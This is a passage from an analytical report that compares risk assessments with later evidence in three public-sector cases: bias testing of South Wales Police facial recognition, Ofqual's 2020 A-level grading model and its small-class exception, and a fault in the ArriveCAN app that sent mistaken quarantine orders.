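The police won on the other two grounds. The judges found the use of the cameras proportionate on both occasions. The effect on Bridges was negligible, and in their view it did not carry more weight because thousands of other people had the same experience. They also rejected a complaint about the force's policy document on sensitive data, partly because both deployments predated the law that required one. By then both sides accepted that police had the power to use live facial recognition. The court issued a declaration but did not ban the technology.

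The judges found that the force had never checked the software for bias, either itself or through an independent expert. They did not find that the software was biased. Bridges had not alleged that it was, and the judges had no evidence of it.

### The 2023 test of live recognition

Five years after the trial began, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were then using. Mansfield's (2023) *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* reports that volunteers and hired extras walked through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later ran the video against its own watchlists, including one with about 178,000 photographs of other people, so any match to it would be false.

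At the software's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 percent of the participants on a watchlist. About 1 in 60,000 passers-by would set off a false alert with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Bridges's lawyers estimated that the force scanned about 12,000 faces per deployment. At that rate, the shorter watchlist would produce about one false alert every five deployments, and the longer one would produce about two per deployment.

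Whether false matches fell unequally across groups depended on the threshold. At 0.64 or above, there were no false matches. At 0.6, seven participants had false matches, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black participants than Asian or white participants had a false match. Mansfield sensibly recommended using 0.6 or above where possible. However, with only seven participants falsely matched at 0.6, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

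South Wales Police announced on 5 April 2023 that it would bring back its facial recognition cameras. The headline of ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) quoted a report's finding of "no risk of bias". The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the same report confirmed significant biases, which police could reduce by choosing their settings. The group's claim was closer to the evidence on race, because the software showed a racial gap at low thresholds. In May, Mansfield told MPs he believed police did not use such thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

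The test does not settle whether the software that scanned Bridges was biased, because the laboratory tested a later version. The force had been using an algorithm called M20 since October 2017, according to Cardiff University's evaluation of the trial.

The laboratory also tested the two forces' own retrospective tool, which ranked the right person first in every search. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* summarised this as "no demographic performance variation". But every search was for someone in the database, so the result does not show whose face the tool would wrongly suggest when the right person was missing.

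### The 2025 test of the Police National Database

Police across the UK can also search the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The retrospective search tool uses different software, from Cognitec, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how the tool performed when the laboratory used photographs of the 401 people from the earlier study to search for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and white people.

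When the right person was in this database and the laboratory set no threshold, the software put that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match would be wrong. The table gives the share of these searches that returned at least one match at a threshold of 0.8. Cognitec's scores are not on the same scale as NEC's, so this threshold is not comparable with those in the live test.

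| Person searched for | Searches returning a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Male | 1.5% |
| Female | 3.8% |
| Black male | 0.4% |
| Black female | 9.9% |

Black women had by far the highest rate. An audit that examined race and sex separately would have understated it. Rates on the real database may differ because it is about a hundred times larger and has a different mix of people.

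A false match in a retrospective search is mainly a risk to people whose photographs are in the database, because police may investigate them. The laboratory assessed the software's suggestions before any officer reviewed them, so its figures do not measure how many innocent people came under suspicion.

### How a threshold changes the gap

Suppose police run 10,000 searches for Black people and 10,000 for white people, none of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory's rates imply that 550 searches for Black people and 4 for white people would produce a false match. At 0.9, the laboratory found no false matches for any group.

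The higher threshold makes the software miss more people who are in the database. At 0.9, it found 98 percent of Asian people, 91 percent of white people and 87 percent of Black people. Without a threshold, it would miss almost nobody, but every search would return a list of candidates, even if the right person was not in the database.

The gap changes with the threshold because images of two different people tend to get higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. A threshold of 0.8 excludes nearly all false matches for white people, but not for Black women. Raising it to 0.9 excludes them for both groups, along with some correct matches. Calling the software biased or unbiased therefore means little without specifying the threshold and the type of error.

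### The response

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". At that setting, it returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database. The laboratory's figure was 91.9 percent at a threshold of 0.9, so police were evidently using a lower threshold.

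Police had a practical reason to prefer a lower threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. More suspects can mean more solved crimes, but here they also meant that more innocent people were flagged, disproportionately Black or Asian people.

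The Home Office said that a trained operator and an investigator must check every match and look for other evidence, and that police leaders had reissued guidance and updated their equality assessments. The department had also bought a replacement algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. It asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of the technology and expected that work to begin before the end of March.

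The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before its public statement. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Four months earlier, the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police* (2025) had rated the two forces' retrospective use of facial recognition "high" for data protection compliance. That audit checked processes and procedures, which a force can follow correctly even if its software makes more errors for some groups.

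Police are still testing and using live recognition. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported in March on a live system from another company, Corsight, using data from the same volunteers and extras. The court's concern about who goes on a watchlist also remains. According to Computer Weekly, officers from South Wales and London told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they chose images by the type of crime attached to them, without assessing the threat each person posed.

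### Verdicts

Racial bias in live facial recognition counts as a missed risk because South Wales Police ruled it out and later tests found it at low match thresholds. Those tests do not show that the bias harmed anyone on the street.

| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live scanning of people who are not on a watchlist | About 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, mostly before the DPIA; scanning continued after it | DPIA, 2018 | Foreseen |
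| Too much freedom for officers to choose whom to look for and where | The Court of Appeal found the live use unlawful for this reason | DPIA, 2018 | Missed |
| More false live alerts for Black people | A significant gap at 0.58 and below in later software; original software not tested | Equality impact assessment, 2017 | Missed |
| More false matches for Black and Asian people and for women in the national database | At a threshold of 0.8, 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people; 3.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men | The force's assessments of the live trial, 2017 and 2018 | Out of scope |

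## England's 2020 exam grading algorithm

In 2020 the government cancelled A-level exams in England because of COVID-19 and asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange replacement grades. Students usually take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to select applicants. The grades students received that August came largely from a statistical model. Ofqual did a good deal of work on equality, unlike South Wales Police, which the Court of Appeal criticised the same month for never checking its software for bias. Ofqual published a literature review and several statistical analyses, but none of them examined who would gain from the model's exception for small classes. It withdrew the model four days after the results came out.

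### How the model set grades

Schools sent the exam boards their judgement of the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and of the pupil's rank among classmates with the same grade. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the interim report it released with the results, explains that teachers tend to be better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades.

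The teachers' grades were far more generous than recent exam results. They would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51 to 65 percent. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted what pupils could achieve on a good day. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years, and Ofqual also worried that pupils whose schools graded cautiously would lose out to pupils whose schools graded generously. It tested 11 models and chose one that, for most large classes, used teachers' rankings of pupils but not the teachers' grades.

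The interim report illustrates the method with a school that has 35 pupils in a subject:

1. The exam board looks up the school's results in that subject for the previous three years. In this school, 42.7 percent of pupils got a B or better.
2. It compares the current pupils' GCSE results, from exams at 16, with those of the earlier pupils. Given national patterns, 43.7 percent of the current pupils should get a B or better, against 38.3 percent of the earlier ones. The current class is therefore 5.4 percentage points stronger.
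3. It scales this difference down because some pupils have no GCSE records on file. Here the lower of the two matching rates is 89 percent, so the school's predicted share becomes 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5 percent.
4. It hands out grades by rank. The top 17 pupils get a B or better, because 17 out of 35 is the closest match to 47.5 percent.
5. The boards then adjust the grade boundaries nationally, which moves some pupils near a boundary up or down.

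A pupil's own GCSE results affected only the number of good grades available to the whole class. The teachers' ranking decided who got them.

### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when only a handful of pupils have taken a subject, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered in 2020, *a*, and the total entered over the earlier years, *b*, which is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*). If this was 5 or less, pupils received the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the grades came from the model alone. In between, the exam board blended the teachers' grades with the model's, and the weight on the teachers' grades fell steadily from 100 percent to zero as the class size rose.

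For example, at each of two hypothetical schools, teachers award half the class an A and half a B, and this year's pupils have GCSE results that match those of earlier pupils.

| | Small class | Large class |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils this year | 4 | 30 |
| Pupils in the previous three years | 5 | 90 |
| Size under the formula | 4.4 | 45 |
| Past results | 20% A, 40% B, 40% C | 20% A, 40% B, 40% C |
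| Teachers' grades | 2 A, 2 B | 15 A, 15 B |
| Grades before the national adjustment | 2 A, 2 B | 6 A, 12 B, 12 C |
| Pupils whose grade falls | 0 | 21 |

A school that had taught four pupils every year would have a size of 6, because it had 12 earlier pupils, so it would not be fully exempt. But the teachers' grades would still carry 90 percent of the weight, and with so few pupils, all four would keep their teachers' grades after rounding.

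Ofqual expected this exception to raise results. It considered lowering everyone's grades slightly to compensate, but decided that this would penalise pupils in larger classes by putting their grades below what the statistics predicted. That objection was reasonable, but pupils in large classes still had to compete for university places with pupils who had kept their generous grades.

### What the equality documents examined

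Ofqual first looked at bias in teachers' grades. Lee and Walter (2020), in *Equality impact assessment*, reviewed the research in April and found that the effects of sex, ethnicity and special educational needs were generally small and varied between subjects. Teachers probably overestimated poorer pupils more than others in general, but less among high achievers, though nobody had estimated these effects properly. Lee and Walter found no research on bias in teachers' rankings of pupils, which the model would rely on much more than grades. They mentioned private schools only to report that those schools' predictions for university applicants had been among the most accurate.

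Ofqual said in *GCSEs*, an article in the education magazine Tes, that this review had informed an equality impact assessment published with its consultation. Ofqual was still testing models at that stage.

Because the chosen model relied on past results, it might have been unfair to schools whose intake had changed. Ofqual's *Equalities analysis*, from June, examined this risk using exam results from 2018 and 2019. If the share of girls at a school rose from 50 to 60 percent, the share of pupils with at least a grade 4 in GCSE English rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A school would need about 150 entrants, twice the average, for this difference to change one pupil's grade. The largest effect was in GCSE maths, where a 10-point increase in the share of highly deprived pupils was associated with a 0.7-point fall in the share with at least a grade 4. The analysis provided useful evidence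 about intake but did not cover class size.

The interim report contains two more equality analyses. For the first, Ofqual ran two versions of the model on 2019 data and checked whether their predictions were less accurate for schools with more girls, poorer pupils, ethnic minority pupils or pupils with special needs. Most of the effects were tiny. For the second, it compared the 2020 grades of such groups with their results in the previous two years. Neither analysis compared private schools with state schools. When Ofqual tested the model's accuracy, it also left out the exception and assumed that teachers had ranked every pupil correctly.

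Yet Ofqual had calculated how much the exception would inflate grades. It simulated teachers who were one grade too generous for 30 percent of pupils, and tried three pairs of size limits. The limits it chose, 5 and 15, raised the share of A-level grades at A or above by 0.9 percentage points overall. Stricter limits of 1 and 10 would have halved the increase, while looser limits of 10 and 20 would have raised it to 1.5 points. In 14 subjects, all but one of them languages, the chosen limits raised the share at A*, or at A and above, by more than 5 points. Ofqual did not report which kinds of school had the small classes, so its equality work covered the teachers' grades and the main formula but not the complete system.

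### Warnings before results day

The House of Commons Education Committee warned on 7 July that the model could be unfair to certain institutions and called on Ofqual to publish it immediately so that outsiders could examine it. According to Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, Ofqual did not publish it until 13 August, the day of the A-level results. The Royal Statistical Society had also pressed for more independent statisticians among Ofqual's advisers. It proposed two, but they did not join because of the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign.

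Other warnings were about teachers. In April, the Equality and Human Rights Commission asked the government to guide schools so that teachers' grades and rankings would not be biased against ethnic minority pupils, according to Tes' *Equalities watchdog warns Ofqual over GCSE grading bias* (2020).

Ofqual's chair, Taylor, later defended the consultation in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*. He pointed out that 89 percent of respondents had agreed with Ofqual's aims for adjusting teachers' grades, and that the teaching unions had supported the approach. But people can agree that grades should be consistent between schools without having seen the formula meant to achieve this.

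Publishing the model earlier would probably have exposed the problem. The day after the interim report appeared, Philip Nye and Dave Thompson of FFT Education Datalab, a research group, explained how the small-class exception favoured private schools. Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported their analysis, which found that private schools had far more small groups of entrants in subjects such as music and modern languages.

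### Who gained on results day

The model lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.2 percent. Overall results still rose slightly, and the rise was largest in subjects with many small classes. The last column below compares the actual share of grades at A or above with the share that Ofqual had predicted from pupils' GCSE results.

| A-level subject | Schools where teachers' grades stood | Schools where the model alone decided | A or A* grades above prediction, in percentage points |
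|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 72% | 3% | 19.7 |
| Music | 69% | 3% | 17.5 |
| German | 70% | 2% | 15.8 |
| Psychology | 8% | 71% | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 9% | 71% | 0.4 |

The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, from 43.9 to 48.6 percent. It rose by 2.0 points at comprehensives, 1.7 at academies, 1.2 at selective state schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often have large classes.

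Ofqual included these figures in the interim report and commented that the differences reflected those of a typical year, which is hard to accept given its own table. In 2019 the share of top grades fell at all five kinds of institution, by 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points, so the changes differed by at most 0.8 points. In 2020 they differed by as much as 4.4 points.

Ofqual had foreseen that the exception would favour private schools, although Geoff Barton, who led a union of school and college leaders, told Tes that "nobody saw this coming". Taylor told MPs in September that the exception had benefited private schools in particular, along with some small state schools, special schools and hospital schools, and that Ofqual had known about this but could not find a solution. He added that the model still reduced private schools' overall advantage compared with accepting every teacher's grade.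 He gave no figures in his statement, but the claim is plausible because the model did lower grades in private schools' larger classes. Nobody has established how much of the 4.7-point rise came from the exception.

A week before results day, Ofqual expected unreliable results for some pupils, according to minutes of an emergency board meeting. On results day, it offered its data to the Department for Education because it lacked the "capacity" to analyse the effects on individual schools, according to emails obtained by Tes. On 17 August, Ofqual announced that pupils would receive their teachers' grades instead. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils kept the model's grade if it was higher.

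### Did poorer pupils lose out?

The answer depends on whether one compares the model's grades with the teachers' grades or with earlier exam results. The table gives both comparisons for A-level grades at C or above, with pupils grouped by how deprived their neighbourhood is. The last column comes from Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020).

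| Pupils | Exam results, 2019 | Model's grades, 2020 | Drop from teachers' grades, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 72.6% | 74.6% | 10.4 |
| Middle third | 77.2% | 78.2% | 9.5 |
| Best-off third | 80.3% | 81.0% | 8.3 |

Many people accused the model of bias because it took more C grades away from poorer pupils than from others. But poorer pupils still did better than their predecessors, and the gap between the poorest and best-off thirds narrowed from 7.7 to 6.4 points. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that at A and A\*, better-off pupils lost more compared with the grades their teachers had given them.

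Ofqual attributed the larger drop to teachers' tendency to overestimate disadvantaged pupils, but acknowledged that firm conclusions were difficult. The pattern fits what Lee and Walter had reported in April, that teachers overestimated poorer pupils more in general but less among high achievers. The small-class exception may also have contributed, if poorer pupils were less often in small classes.

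Ofqual's later analyses supported its position. *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (November 2020) reported that the model's grades would have followed the usual relationships between pupils' backgrounds and results more closely than the final grades did, though the differences were small either way. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) found that poorer pupils, pupils with special needs or disabilities, and those who spoke another language at home had not been disadvantaged.

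The regulator was assessing its own work, but its published figures mostly support its assessment. One less favourable result is that the share of grades at A or above barely changed among pupils eligible for free school meals, from 18.1 to 18.0 percent, while it rose from 24.2 to 25.1 percent among other pupils. The eligible pupils had slightly weaker GCSE results than eligible pupils the year before, which may explain some of the wider gap.

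These findings are compatible with an advantage for private schools. Ofqual tested whether poor pupils as a group did worse than in earlier years, and the exception affected too few pupils to change the result much. Ofqual also lacked data on neighbourhood deprivation for 16 percent of the A-level entries in its analysis. Whittaker (2020) reported in *Exams 2020* that the GCSE pupils without such data who may have received inflated grades were mostly at private schools. The inflation affected about 6,300 entries and appeared in the teachers' grades as well as the model's, so the model was not its only cause.

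### Fair to groups, unfair to individuals

A model can give every social group the right share of good grades but still give them to the wrong pupils. If nobody at a school had earned an A* in a subject for three years, a brilliant pupil in a large class there would usually miss out on one too, unless the class's GCSE results were strong enough to allow an A*. Taylor estimated that the problem of bright pupils at historically low-attaining schools affected about 0.2 percent of grades. If that share held for A levels, about 1,400 grades would be affected. Ofqual could not tell in advance which grades were wrong, and relied on appeals to correct them.

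Many more pupils received a grade below the one their teachers had submitted. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 percent of the model's A-level grades were within one grade of the teachers'. But a university place can depend on one grade, and most A-level students take three subjects, so small reductions add up. According to Ofqual, about 10 percent of candidates had model grades that were, in total, three or more grades below their final ones. Only 0.2 percent of individual grades were that far below, so most of these candidates must have lost a grade or two in several subjects. Ofqual found that no particular group had a substantially higher risk of such a gap.

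Nobody can know how many of these reductions were mistakes, because nobody sat the exams. Exam grades are also less precise than people tend to assume. In tests on 2019 data, the model predicted the right grade about as often as examiners award the grade that a senior examiner would, though the tests somewhat overstated the model's accuracy because they assumed perfect rankings. A pupil who gets a low grade in an exam has also had a chance to earn a better one. Taylor concluded that the public would not trust any system that denied pupils this chance, and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable.

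Restoring the teachers' grades reversed the model's reductions, but it did not undo the distress of the first few days or the disruption to university admissions. Pupils could also sit exams in the autumn, but this was little help to those who needed a university place before then.

### Verdicts

Ofqual's forecasts about small classes count as predictions because it made them before the results, even though outsiders saw the interim report too late to act on it. The "missed" verdict applies only to what Ofqual published, since Taylor said Ofqual knew private schools would benefit.

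| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' grades biased against some groups | Ofqual found no substantial bias in 2021 | Literature review, April 2020 | Not borne out |
| A wider gap between poorer and better-off pupils | No systematic disadvantage, though the free school meals gap grew slightly at the top grades | Interim report, August 2020 | Not borne out |
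| Inflated grades in small classes | Top grades up to 19.7 points above prediction in the main subjects | Interim report, August 2020 | Foreseen |
| Private schools gaining most from the small-class exception | Top grades up 4.7 points, against 2.0 at comprehensives; Ofqual's chair confirmed that the exception contributed | Interim report, August 2020 | Missed |
| Low grades for bright pupils at schools with weak past results | About 0.2 percent of grades affected, by Ofqual's estimate | Literature review, April 2020, and intake analysis, June 2020 | Out of scope |

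## Canada's ArriveCAN app and mistaken quarantine orders

In the summer of 2022, a Canadian government app mistakenly ordered about 10,200 vaccinated travellers to quarantine, although the rules exempted them. The app, ArriveCAN, collected health and travel information from people entering Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eight months before the mistaken orders, the Public Health Agency of Canada had published an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) of one of the app's functions. ArriveCAN's developers kept releasing new versions, whereas Ofqual dropped its grading model within days of using it once, and one of the new ArriveCAN versions introduced the fault.

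### How Canada scores an algorithm

Canada's federal rules on automated decisions took effect in April 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. They require departments to complete an AIA for software that makes decisions about members of the public or helps officials make them. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures that reduce those risks. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the scoring works as follows:

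1. The answers about risks add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.
2. The answers about mitigation add up to a separate score of at most 77 points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 percent of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The tool converts the result into a percentage and assigns a level: Level I up to 25 percent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV above that.

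The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. These are the main ones in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Same as Level III |
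| Explanation of decisions | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

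An assessment by the immigration department, IRCC, shows how the points add up. It covers two tools that sort applications for work permits from people already in Canada. The tools can approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases but cannot refuse anyone, and officers make all the final decisions. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) give a raw score of 52, made up as follows:

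| Part of the questionnaire | Answers that added points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Slow service without the tools (2), public scrutiny or litigation (3), very high stakes (4) | 9 |
| Algorithm | None; the department answered that the method was neither secret nor hard to explain | 0 |
| Type of decision | Immigration services | 1 |
| Role of the software | Partial automation (2), assessments that need judgement (4), work that humans would not otherwise do (2), users outside the team that built it (4) | 12 |
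| Effects of the decision | Reversible (1), may last for months or longer (2), "little to no impact" in five areas (5) | 8 |
| Data | Personal information, several sources, links to other systems and similar answers | 22 |
| Total | | 52 |

The mitigation score of 35 was too low for a deduction, and the system received a Level II rating. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, but the result would be similar on today's scale, where 52 out of 169 points is 31 percent. Even with enough mitigation to earn the deduction, the score would fall only to 44.2 points, or 26 percent, which is still Level II.

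In this example, the answers about data contributed nearly three times as many points as the answers about effects. The department also rated those effects itself. It answered that the stakes were very high but that the tools would have little or no impact on anyone's economic interests, because they could not refuse an application. That reasoning holds only if officers make every refusal themselves. The instructions also require anyone who does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its own system.

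### What the ArriveCAN assessment covered

ArriveCAN launched on 29 April 2020 after five weeks of development, according to the Canada Border Services Agency (2022), which built it for the Public Health Agency. It became mandatory for air travellers that November. From July 2021, travellers also used it to submit proof of vaccination, which could exempt them from a 14-day quarantine.

The Public Health Agency's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) covered the automated reading of these documents. The app used optical character recognition, which converts images of text into text a computer can process. The Open Government Portal, where departments publish their assessments, lists its release date as 27 October 2021. By then the app had been running for 18 months and collecting evidence of vaccination for more than three months.

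The agency rated the system Level II because it considered the effects of the app's results "reversible and brief in duration", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation report, *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023). If the app failed to recognise a valid document, a border officer would inspect it and decide whether the traveller had to quarantine. This was a reasonable answer to the failure the agency had in mind, since a traveller with an unreadable certificate would lose only a few minutes at the border.

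Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, thought the assessment contradicted itself. She pointed out in Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022) that one section allowed decisions "without direct human involvement", while another said the app would only assist human decision-makers.

The first statement was probably standard wording. IRCC's work permit assessment contains the same sentence in its list of rules for Level II systems, even though officers make every final decision in that system. The sentence describes what the rules permit at that level, not how a particular system works. The form is confusing if an expert in the field can misread it this way. Scassa's underlying concern about who made the decisions still proved justified.

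A Level III rating would have required a human to make the final decision. That requirement might not have changed the app, because the Public Health Agency already believed that officers were making it. But the rating would also have required the head of the department to approve the system and the government to publish more about how it worked. The assessment instead described the technology as a trade secret, Global News reported, which made it harder for outsiders to obtain details.

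### How a saved form became a quarantine order

The border agency released version 3.0 of the app on 28 June 2022. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada traced how a fault in the version for Apple devices led to the mistaken orders:

1. A traveller started a form, selected the people on the trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it.
2. The app should then have worked out whether the traveller was exempt from quarantine, for example because of a valid proof of vaccination. It recorded the answer in a field called "quarantine_exempted". For these saved forms it never did the calculation properly, so the field kept its default value, "false".
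3. At the border, an officer looked up the traveller in a separate program called Contact Trace. This program did not display the field and made its own assessment, which correctly showed that the traveller was vaccinated and exempt.
4. The officer saw nothing wrong and changed nothing. ArriveCAN updated its field only if an officer changed something in Contact Trace, so the value stayed "false".
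5. After the traveller had entered Canada, the app automatically sent notifications and emails with orders to quarantine and report any symptoms, under threat of a fine of up to $5,000.
6. The Public Health Agency received the same wrong value. Its staff could then telephone travellers who had not responded, in the belief that they had to quarantine.

The officers had therefore made the right decision, but the app acted on its own incorrect record. An officer could not have corrected the error by checking the traveller's documents more carefully.

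| Date in 2022 | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | The border agency releases version 3.0 | 0 |
| 14 July | It identifies the fault | 16 |
| 20 July | It releases a corrected version | 22 |
| 25 July | The Public Health Agency receives the list of affected travellers | 27 |
| 26 July | The Public Health Agency tells them by email to ignore the orders | 28 |
| 4 August | It sends a second email | 37 |

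A traveller who arrived on 28 June and obeyed the order would have completed the 14 days of quarantine before the agency identified the fault. Anyone who arrived in the following two weeks and did the same would have finished by about the day of the first email. The effects were therefore not brief, and for these people they were not reversible.

Nobody knows how many people obeyed the mistaken orders. Since May, staff on the government's telephone lines had been telling vaccinated callers with this problem to ignore the messages and explain their situation if an enforcement officer called. But travellers told Global News that they had reached automated messages or agents who could not discuss the problem.

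Matt Malone, then a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, described the effects to a parliamentary committee in late 2022. After he wrote about the fault in a newspaper, he received "numerous harrowing stories", and he believed that elderly and rural Canadians had suffered most. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #49 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he also told the committee that the app's privacy notice at the time threatened fines of up to $750,000 or six months in jail for disobeying an order. Because the people he heard from chose to write to him, their stories are evidence that some travellers suffered, but not of how common this was.

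### Could the agency have caught the fault?

The border agency told the Commissioner that it had run more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 before releasing it. It had also run more than 2,700 regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing features. It argued that no one can find every error before a release and that "Reasonableness cannot be equated to perfection." The Commissioner agreed with the principle but found that the agency had broken the Privacy Act by failing to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate.

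His first objection was that the agency had not shown that the circumstances were unusual. Saving a form on a phone and finishing it later is ordinary. After the fault became known, the agency added 100 regression tests for the save feature, which suggests that its earlier tests had not covered the feature well.

The agency also knew before the release that vaccinated travellers could receive mistaken quarantine orders. By 27 April 2022, two months earlier, its website offered a help form for people "receiving notifications from ArriveCAN to quarantine" although they had qualified as fully vaccinated at the border.

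This evidence does not show that the agency knew about the fault in saved forms, which came with version 3.0. But the agency could have guarded against mistaken orders without knowing what would cause them. Contact Trace held the correct information for every affected traveller, so automatically comparing the two records before each order would have exposed the fault. The Commissioner proposed a stricter safeguard, under which the app would send an order only after an officer had actively recorded a decision that the traveller must quarantine. Either safeguard would have been more useful than more general testing.

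The agency also cited the pressure of the pandemic in its defence. The government renewed its emergency orders every 30 or 60 days, and the agency said the constant changes had forced it to compromise on its usual practices. This would have been a good excuse in the spring of 2020, but by June 2022 the app was more than two years old, and the agency did not point to any urgent new rule that had led to the error.

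The agency had a stronger case on detection. The fault affected only 0.5 percent of the forms submitted in those weeks, and the Commissioner accepted that routine data monitoring would probably not have revealed it. He thought complaints from travellers should have revealed it within days, but the agency had been receiving occasional complaints of this kind before the release, which may have made a sudden increase harder to recognise.

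*ArriveCAN* (2024), an audit by the Auditor General of Canada, found wider problems with testing. The government released 177 versions of the app in two and a half years, 25 of them with substantial changes. Of these 25, 12 had no evidence of user testing, 10 had incomplete results and only 3 had complete ones. The audit cites version 3.0 as an example of what can go wrong without assurance that testing is complete, but does not give that version's test record. Tests may have been run without being documented, and the agency's figure of 1,800 may well be correct, but the missing records make it harder to verify.

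The border agency at first refused to correct the travellers' records, arguing that it no longer used them and would delete them after two years. It told the Commissioner that it had corrected them on 30 May 2023, the day his findings went to Parliament.

### Updates without a new assessment

Malone told the committee that the government had ignored its own rules on automated decisions. He knew of only one AIA for ArriveCAN, completed a year and a half after the launch. The rules also required a new assessment after significant updates, he said, but the government had put the updates in the app store without one.

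His complaint about the launch is open to dispute. The 2021 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's rules covered systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, and work on ArriveCAN had begun in March. The first version was also largely a digital form for contact and health details, so it may not have counted as an automated decision system.

His complaint about the updates is stronger. The same text required departments to update an AIA whenever a system's functions or scope changed. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the contracting practices of the Canada Border Services Agency* (2026) lists two major releases between the assessment and version 3.0. In January 2022, the developers reorganised the app around travellers' vaccination status instead of their reason for travelling. In April, they relaxed the requirements for fully vaccinated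 travellers. Both releases changed the rules the app used to process travellers, and the first in particular seems to have called for a new assessment.

The Public Health Agency wrote the assessment, but it no longer owned ArriveCAN when the fault appeared. The Auditor General of Canada reports that ownership had passed to the border agency on 1 April 2022, three months earlier.

Malone blamed the June fault on adding an optional customs declaration to the Apple version. The Commissioner did not identify the change that caused it, but Malone's explanation fits the finding that no urgent public health rule was involved.

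A new assessment would probably not have revealed the fault, because a questionnaire about data, reversibility and effects on rights does not test what happens when someone saves a form in the app. Officials also could not reasonably have answered dozens of questions before each of 177 releases, many of which fixed small problems. But a review in early 2022 would have given them a reason to ask whether the app still sent quarantine orders only when an officer had decided on one, which an engineer who knew both programs could have answered in an afternoon.

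The Treasury Board Secretariat has since tightened the rules. The 2021 text required departments to complete an AIA before a system went live, but set no deadline for publishing it. Departments must now publish it before launch and review it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Secretariat's current guidance recommends more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or operate in rapidly changing conditions, and ArriveCAN met both criteria. Departments still write and update their own assessments, so the new rules depend on someone noticing when a software update changes the system an assessment describes.

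### Verdicts

Two failures together caused the mistaken orders, so each gets its own verdict. The fault in saved forms was outside the scope of the assessment, which covered how an earlier version of the app read vaccination documents. But the Public Health Agency relied on officers' checks when it rated the effects as brief and reversible, and it did not consider that the app might not act on the result of a check. The second verdict assumes that the two programs were already connected in the same way in October 2021, which the Commissioner's findings do not establish.

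| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
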